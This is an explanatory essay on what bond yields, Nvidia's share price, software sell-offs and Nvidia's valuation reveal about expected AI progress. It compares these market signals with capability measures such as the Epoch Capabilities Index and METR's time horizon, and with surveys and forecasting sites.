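Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, oddly, didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad. In another Metaculus forecast, the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 around slower ones. Most of those increases came in 2022 and 2023. The probability has been above 95% since then, so it has had little room to rise.

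### Nvidia's shares around the same releases

Andrews and Farboodi ran the same test on Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, using the 30-day window. They chose Nvidia because several leading developers use its chips. Nvidia's shares and the index mostly followed their placebo averages around both faster and slower releases, except for short periods early in the window. Nvidia's share price rose almost tenfold between January 2023 and January 2026, but it didn't reliably do better around the release of impressive models than at other times.

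This study is the most direct test of whether Nvidia's share price responds to news about AI capability, and it found no consistent response. But it could easily have missed a moderate one. If Nvidia's shares typically move by 3% a day, random moves add up to about 23% over 60 trading days. The study period has room for only about 13 non-overlapping windows of that length, so the average reaction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points (23 / √13). A reaction would need to be about 13% per release to stand out clearly.

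An average gain of 5% per release would probably have been too small to detect, yet 30 such gains would more than quadruple Nvidia's share price. So the null result doesn't rule out that AI progress contributed to the stock's rise.

The share price is a poor guide to how good any particular model is. If releases typically moved the price by 5% up or down and everything else moved it by 23%, releases would account for about 4% of the variance over the window.

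There are also good reasons to expect a small average reaction. Nvidia's customers order chips long before they release the models trained on them, so investors may learn more about chip demand from spending plans than from the models. If some advances raise expected chip demand while others lower it, the average reaction can be close to zero even when each reaction is large.

### Why bond yields might fall

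According to the rate equation, faster expected growth should raise interest rates, so the fall in yields after model releases is a puzzle. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, concluded that releases had led investors to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both. The title of a later version was a question about whether markets believe in transformative AI, and the blog Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract with a one-word answer, "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Yields fell in every version, and it was mainly the list of possible explanations that changed.

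In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, if γ is 2, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

Both totals are hard to believe. Investors who in 2022 expected 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have had to start at 2.93% or higher to fall by 2.93 points, but the whole ten-year real interest rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Other news may have reversed some of the changes between releases, but then it is hard to explain why investors kept being surprised in the same direction.

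Andrews and Farboodi also have evidence that extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Extinction risk cancels out of the relative price of two bonds, as it does with shares, but long-dated ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones around model releases. This suggests investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

Yields can also fall while expected growth rises if the gains from AI are unequal. In Maresca's model, workers who expect to lose income to AI buy safe bonds, and in Caballero's, the people who gain from AI save much of their new wealth. These explanations avoid the implausible totals, but nobody has tested them directly against the release dates.

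**Safer public finances.** In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron apply their argument about safer government debt to this puzzle. If they are right, the price of insurance against an American default should fall around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it changed little. If only government debt had become safer, the extra yield on company bonds might also have widened around faster releases, but it didn't. This is evidence against the explanation, though AI news could also have changed the risk of lending to companies.

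The 2026 study's conclusion that investors take transformative AI seriously goes slightly further than the evidence. Yields can move by 0.1 percentage points for much smaller reasons. Onmanorama reported that short-dated yields rose by that much on the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, when investors sold bonds to buy technology shares. This example shows that AI-related news can affect government bonds without anyone changing their view of long-run economic growth, although money moving between shares and bonds doesn't obviously explain the study's result, since the S&P 500 showed no matching fall.

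### Open and closed models

All the models in the main 2026 sample came from companies that keep their best models *closed*, meaning available only through the developer's own service or its partners. Developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers both kinds, comparing 24 closed releases with 23 open ones.

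| Fifteen trading days after release | Change in thirty-year Treasury yield | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | down 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points | 0.01 or less |
| Open models | up 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points | 0.04 to 0.08 |

When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the fall after closed releases and the rise after open releases roughly cancelled out. The fall and the gap between the two groups held up well in further tests, but the rise was less certain.

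Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may be reacting to who will profit from it. A closed model could concentrate the gains among a few companies and their shareholders, who save a lot. An open model could lead many businesses to borrow and invest in their own AI. Björkegren mentions both kinds of explanation but doesn't claim that the data can distinguish between them.

The two studies disagree about whether market reactions depend on how a release changed the Metaculus forecast. Björkegren found no consistent difference between releases that moved the forecast date closer and those that moved it further away, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found most of their effect in that difference. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around releases that moved the date closer, but the statistical evidence was weaker.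 There are too few releases to resolve the disagreement.

Björkegren's results for shares are even less certain. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and the S&P 500 all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, the difference disappeared for the S&P 500 and reversed slightly for Google and Amazon. Nvidia's weaker performance around open releases would make sense if investors thought open models would make AI cheaper to run, as they apparently did in January 2025.

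### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could reason through hard problems at a low cost. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and the company lost $589 billion of market value. Investors worried that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they could build and run good models this cheaply.

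R1 was good news about capability, so in terms of the signal equation, b was negative.

Investors seem to have been wrong about chip demand. Nvidia's revenue rose by about 65% in the fiscal year that began that same day. Cheaper AI may have increased total use, or customers may have gone ahead with existing plans.

The delay also shows how much the results depend on the choice of window. A study covering only the day of R1's release would have missed the fall completely. A longer window would include it, but the fall would then also count towards the estimated effects of other models. It lies within 30 trading days of five releases in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January to GPT-4.5 on 27 February, although R1 isn't in that sample. Their regression can only partly separate overlapping effects, which is another reason to be careful with the null result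 for Nvidia.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

Investors can also react to AI progress by selling shares in companies it might replace. In early February 2026, Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude Cowork, its tool for office work, handle specialised tasks in fields such as law and finance. *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reported that investors panicked at the idea that such tools would make ordinary business software obsolete. Software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion in market value over six straight days of falls, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*, and shares in the legal-information company Thomson Reuters fell 18% in one day.

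S&P Global reported that its index of North American software companies was down more than 20% in the year to 6 February, while the S&P 500 was flat. This sell-off is better evidence about expected AI capability than a general rise in AI shares, which could happen because investors expect more data centres. Investors would sell legal-software companies if they thought AI could do the work.

But it is weak evidence of how capable investors expected AI to become. Software companies could lose profits even if AI were only good enough to give customers a cheaper alternative. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities thought the doomsday scenario investors were pricing in was extremely overblown, because many customers wouldn't risk their data by switching.

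Later that month the worry spread to older technology companies. IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February, after Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still use. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied how the shares of 31 companies moved around 24 February. Over three days, eight companies that maintain or modernise old systems fell 6.4% relative to a group of large software companies. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies, which pay for that work and might save money, fell only 2.6%.

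The difference fits the idea that investors were judging which companies would lose business to AI. However, almost all of the fall came on the first of the three days. When Gong leaves out that day, the first group's loss shrinks to 0.9%. IBM, one of the eight, fell 13%, which alone lowered their average by about 1.6 percentage points.

Another trigger was a fictional account of AI wrecking the business of established companies, which the research firm Citrini had published and many people read that month. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes a survey that asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of companies with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. If experts can't say which way such a boom would move these share prices, it is hard to derive a forecast of AI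 progress from a fall in them.

### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia's shares fell as much as 8% on 9 November 2026 after news about its chief executive that was unrelated to AI capability, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% after the market opened, but the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026) that they were down only 5% by early afternoon. Mikolajczak and Nishant reported for Reuters, in *S&P 500, Nasdaq end lower as Nvidia uncertainty weighs on tech shares*, that the S&P 500 gained 2.5% that week while Nvidia fell for the sixth week in a row.

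The next shock came on 17 November, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia. On 20 November Reuters reported that the inquiry concerned possible accounting problems, and The New York Times confirmed it a day later, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The SEC has not said what it is examining, and many such inquiries end without charges.

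Nvidia closed 14% lower on 20 November. Global Times' *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* called it the steepest one-day fall since January 2025, when investors were reacting to DeepSeek. The cause is only partly clear even in this case, because the shares were already down more than 6% before Reuters published its report, according to IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026). WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reported that the S&P 500 rose 4.7% when Nvidia reinstated Huang three days later, so the news affected far more than one company.

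Investors were also worried that the Democrats' election victories would bring more regulation, according to Los Angeles Times' *Much of Wall Street rises* (2026).

The event window for any model released in early November would have included all of these moves. Averaged over 30 releases, the 31% rise on the day of Huang's return would alone add about one percentage point to Nvidia's apparent reaction to new AI models.

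## How market signals compare with measured AI progress

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Some people took the win as a sign that far more powerful AI was close. During the match, shares in DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, rose about 4%, while the Nasdaq index rose 2%. Tobias Baumann's *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* treats the small difference as evidence against far more powerful AI arriving soon.

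Baumann considered the hypothesis that superintelligent AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Such a system could do every economically useful task better than people, so it would be worth a large part of world output, which was then about $78 trillion a year. If its maker captured only 5% of world output, it would collect $3.9 trillion a year. Even a 10% chance of that income should be worth hundreds of billions of dollars today. Alphabet was worth about $500 billion, so its lead of two percentage points over the Nasdaq came to only $10 billion. Baumann concluded that investors confidently rejected the hypothesis, and that they were probably right.

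More than ten years after the match, AI still can't do every economically useful task better than people. A forecaster who followed investors would have been right so far, but this is a very weak test. A forecaster who gave superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving by now and one who gave it 10% both thought it probably wouldn't, so its absence favours the first only slightly, by 0.98 to 0.90.

Share prices in 2016 were a much worse guide to demand for chips, even though they should reflect it more directly. Nvidia's market value was less than $20 billion at the time of the match and $3.35 trillion in early December 2026. If investors required a return of 10% a year, they expected a company worth $20 billion in 2016 to be worth about $55 billion by then, on average across all the futures they considered possible. They could therefore have given a value of $3.35 trillion a probability of at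 most about 1.7%, even if they expected Nvidia to be worthless in every other case. Either something very unlikely happened or investors badly underestimated the demand for AI.

### Forecasts from 2023

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues inferred long timelines for transformative AI from low real interest rates. They thought the bond market most decisively rejected its arrival within ten years, or by 2033. Their broader claim, about the next 30 to 50 years, can't be checked until the 2050s at the earliest.

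They also made a rough forecast that can now be partly tested. In past data, a ten-year real rate of 1.6%, the American rate at the end of 2022, was followed by average growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. A rate of −0.2%, the British rate at the time, was followed by growth of 0.7%. American growth was a little under 3% in both 2023 and 2024, so the first figure has held up reasonably well. However, most people would have guessed something similar without looking at bonds, and ordinary GDP growth is a poor measure of AI capability, which improved enormously in those two years.

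In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) were even more sceptical. They estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The judges of the contest they wrote for put the chance of AGI by then at between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated their estimate by multiplying ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. They didn't derive it from market prices.

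| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Far more chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% |

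Nvidia's sales and its customers' spending are relevant mainly to the fifth step. If the chip boom made that step certain, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to only 0.9%. If progress in AI made the first three steps certain instead, the estimate would rise to about 10%. The deadline is 17 years away, and the outcome will strongly test a 0.4% forecast only if the event happens.

Longer-term forecasts of this kind are therefore mostly untested. To judge how useful market signals have been, a forecaster has to compare them with the measures of AI capability that researchers publish every few weeks.

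### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 tests, or benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI built it because AI systems keep reaching the top of individual benchmarks, after which the scores stop showing progress. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. In its usual form,

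Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. If a were 0.1, a model with capability 14 points above the difficulty would be expected to score 80%. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the method can place models from different years on one scale.

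Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has since risen by about 14 points a year. That trend implied a score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released three days earlier, scored 174, at the top of that range.

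The index has no natural unit. *General capability*, a critique of such scales, compares it with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. An apparent acceleration could therefore depend partly on how Epoch AI built the scale.

METR's *time horizon* has a more intuitive unit. METR gives AI systems software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and METR reported in November 2026 that public models reached up to 27 hours. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, the figure would have been about 7 hours.

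Some of that difference could be measurement error, because the newer tests use harder tasks. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that many of the tasks are unlike real work. For example, a computer can mark all of them, and none involves dealing with other people or AI agents.

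These are good reasons to doubt any single figure, but they don't undermine the conclusion that AI progress has been fast, because the index and the time horizon are based on mostly different tests and both show a large increase.

### Nvidia's shares and AI progress

The table lists Nvidia's financial figures alongside the best AI models available at each date. The figures up to January 2026 come from Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, and revenue is for the previous twelve months.

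| Date | Market value | Forward multiple | Revenue | Epoch index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $501 billion | 53 | $27 billion | 113 | 30 seconds |
| January 2024 | $1,507 billion | 31 | $61 billion | 126 | 4 minutes |
| January 2025 | $3,493 billion | 36 | $130 billion | 143 | 40 minutes |
| January 2026 | $4,560 billion | 27 | $216 billion | 155 | about 6 hours |
| Early December 2026 | $3,350 billion | 9 | $362 billion | 174 | up to 27 hours |

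(The first index score is for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.)

The forward multiple fell by more than 80% while revenue rose 13-fold and AI improved on both measures. Anyone who used the multiple to gauge expected progress would have forecast a slowdown and missed the fastest improvement on record. The contrast was sharpest in 2026. *NVIDIA's P/E Ratio* (Beren, 2026) put the multiple at 25 in late April, when the best index score was 162. By early December the multiple had fallen to 9 and the score had risen to 174.

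Nvidia's market value rose ninefold between January 2023 and January 2026, but its revenue rose eightfold over the same period, so investors were mostly responding to sales that had already happened or soon would. Its market value tripled in the year to January 2024, even though frontier progress was slow. The best index score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

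If investors foresaw the acceleration that began in September 2024, the 27% fall during 2026 could likewise be a forecast of slower progress, but nobody will be able to check that for a year or two. Investors may also be following capability measures instead of anticipating them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

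Five dates are too few to show whether Nvidia's market value or the index moves first. Across the table, the correlation between the index and the logarithm of market value is 0.84, but almost any two things that grow over the same years will be correlated. The correlation between market value and the calendar date is slightly higher, at 0.87. Comparing changes from one date to the next removes this shared trend, and the correlation between the index and market value becomes about −0.5. With only four changes, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction or absent.

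The market signal also depends on which shares are used. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia's shares were down 15% for the year, while the Philadelphia index of chip companies was up 47%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Huang had resigned that morning, so part of the gap was unrelated to AI capabilities.

A forecaster who extended the Epoch index's trend in September 2024 would have predicted about 146 for November 2026, 28 points too low. Extending the later trend would have missed by only 6 points. Nvidia's multiple never recorded the change in pace, while capability measures recorded it within months but didn't predict it.

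### From computing to capability

Spending on chips would be a better guide to AI progress if economists knew how much capability each extra dollar buys. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer one estimate. They start from the idea that a model's time horizon depends on the computing used to train it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. If efficiency doubles, developers can get the same result from half the computing. Then

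Growth of time horizon = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

where s measures how strongly the time horizon responds. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing. In the long run, the model makes the growth of A a fixed multiple, m, of the growth of experimental computing. If training and experimental computing both grow at a rate k,

Growth of time horizon = s × (1 + m) × k

Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would double every fourteen.

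Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers used their computing power. The relationship flattened a little at the top, and two families are a small sample.

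They also estimated that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training computing also grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly its pace in the years to 2024, effective computing grows almost 16-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half of that growth comes from more computing and the rest from better algorithms. This split understates the importance of chips if researchers need them to find better algorithms.

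OpenAI projected that its computing power would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues used these projections to calculate that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than if past growth continued. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

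Recent progress has been much faster than either path. METR's November report put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the time horizon kept doubling at that rate from 27 hours, it would pass a working month of 167 hours around September 2027.

The discrepancy may come from the model's assumption that computing is the only limit on research, which leaves no room for AI systems to speed up progress by doing researchers' work. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and found that AI was probably already speeding up progress in this way. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause.

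Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If METR is broadly right, capability can accelerate without a matching increase in chip purchases, and an investor who watches only spending will miss the acceleration.

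### Users, researchers and delay

Developers also divide their chips between research and customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and $2 billion on serving users. The split may be quite different now that far more people use AI, and it varies between companies. Cloud providers also rent many chips to businesses that do no AI research.

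*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as research productivity times the square root of research computing, so the pace depends on how a developer divides its computing between research and other uses. Suppose a developer's total computing quadruples in a year and its research productivity stays the same. If research keeps the same share of computing, the pace doubles. If that share falls from 60% to 30%, research computing only doubles and the pace rises by 41%, even though Nvidia sells the same number of chips in both cases.

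The square root is assumed rather than measured, and the model also assumes that more capable AI makes research more productive. As a result, the first half of its capability scale takes 15 months and the second half only 3. Most of that acceleration comes from better AI researchers, because research computing can't grow nearly fast enough to explain it.

Spending also takes time to affect the models that people can use. If a company pays for a data centre in autumn 2026, finishes it 18 months later, and needs another six months to train and test a model, the model comes out in autumn 2028. At 14 points a year, the Epoch index would rise by 28 points in the meantime because of earlier investment and research. Replacing chips in an existing building is much quicker, so the delay depends on the type of capital spending.

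Even finished models can remain undisclosed. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three internal models that were better than anything it had released by 5 November, when METR published its findings. Investors who relied on public benchmarks before then were judging progress by older models.

### The record of spending forecasts

Analysts have found it hard to predict even the spending. *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) notes that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus forecast was for hyperscalers' capital spending to grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% each year. On a base of $100 billion, analysts would have forecast about $120 billion and the companies would have spent more than $150 billion, so the forecasts were at least 20% too low.

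The consensus error for 2026 was larger. In December 2025, the consensus forecast for spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was $527 billion. The companies' October 2026 guidance implies about $795 billion, roughly 50% more. Higher component prices and differences in fiscal years explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Wachter and Wachter's forecast was only 5% too low, but they made it in June, with half the year's information.

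These errors make it hard to say what investors expected. If share prices in December 2025 reflected $527 billion of spending, the extra $268 billion should have been very good news for Nvidia, but its shares fell in 2026. Either investors already expected more spending than analysts did, or they decided that higher spending now would mean lower spending later.

Estimates of how a computing slowdown would delay AI have the same weakness, because they need a forecast of spending. The estimate of a seven-year delay depends on OpenAI's projections for 2028 and beyond, and even forecasts a year ahead have missed by half. The last three forecasts were too low, but if lenders and shareholders stop funding data centres, the next could easily be too high.

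### Surveys and forecasting sites

Instead of inferring expectations from prices, we can ask people what they expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

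The answers depended heavily on the wording. The 50% date for machines being able to do every *occupation* was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks. Survey answers are at least directly about capability, whereas market signals can also reflect interest rates or a chief executive's private life.

Specialists who follow the measurements closely have also been too cautious. On 14 January 2026 a METR researcher published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and by February the ones for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another specialist, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration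 either.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus update much faster than surveys, and their questions have deadlines and written rules. But AI may satisfy those rules by meeting a narrow definition of general intelligence without being able to do most jobs. Forecasters on long-range questions also wait years to learn whether they were right, and they can see and copy each other's answers.

Prediction markets, where people bet money on an outcome, give traders a stronger reason to be accurate but distort the prices of contracts on distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if transformative AI has arrived, and the money earns no interest until then. At a discount rate of 5%, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% will pay only about 31 cents, and even less if money might be worthless after transformative AI arrives. Markets on such questions have often attracted only a few thousand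 dollars, so one enthusiast can move the price.

### Revenue and the price of computing

AI developers' revenue reflects what customers will pay for, so it is more closely tied to capability than chip demand is. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. This fits the acceleration in the capability measures quite well. But revenue can be misleading over a few months too, as OpenAI's then stalled in October and November, just as the best index score reached its record.

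The rental price of a chip measures how scarce computing is and doesn't depend on Nvidia's accounts or management. A futures contract, which fixes a price today for computing delivered later, would add information about when traders expect scarcity. If a chip-hour cost $2 now and $3 for delivery in two years, buyers and sellers would evidently expect a serious shortage.

A lower futures price is harder to interpret. If a chip-hour costs $2 today but $1 for delivery in two years, traders might expect weak demand, or they might expect new chips that do the same work for half the money. AI capability could rise quickly in either case. Comparing prices per unit of computing across several generations of chips partly corrects for this, although the newest AI models may need memory or networking that older chips don't have.
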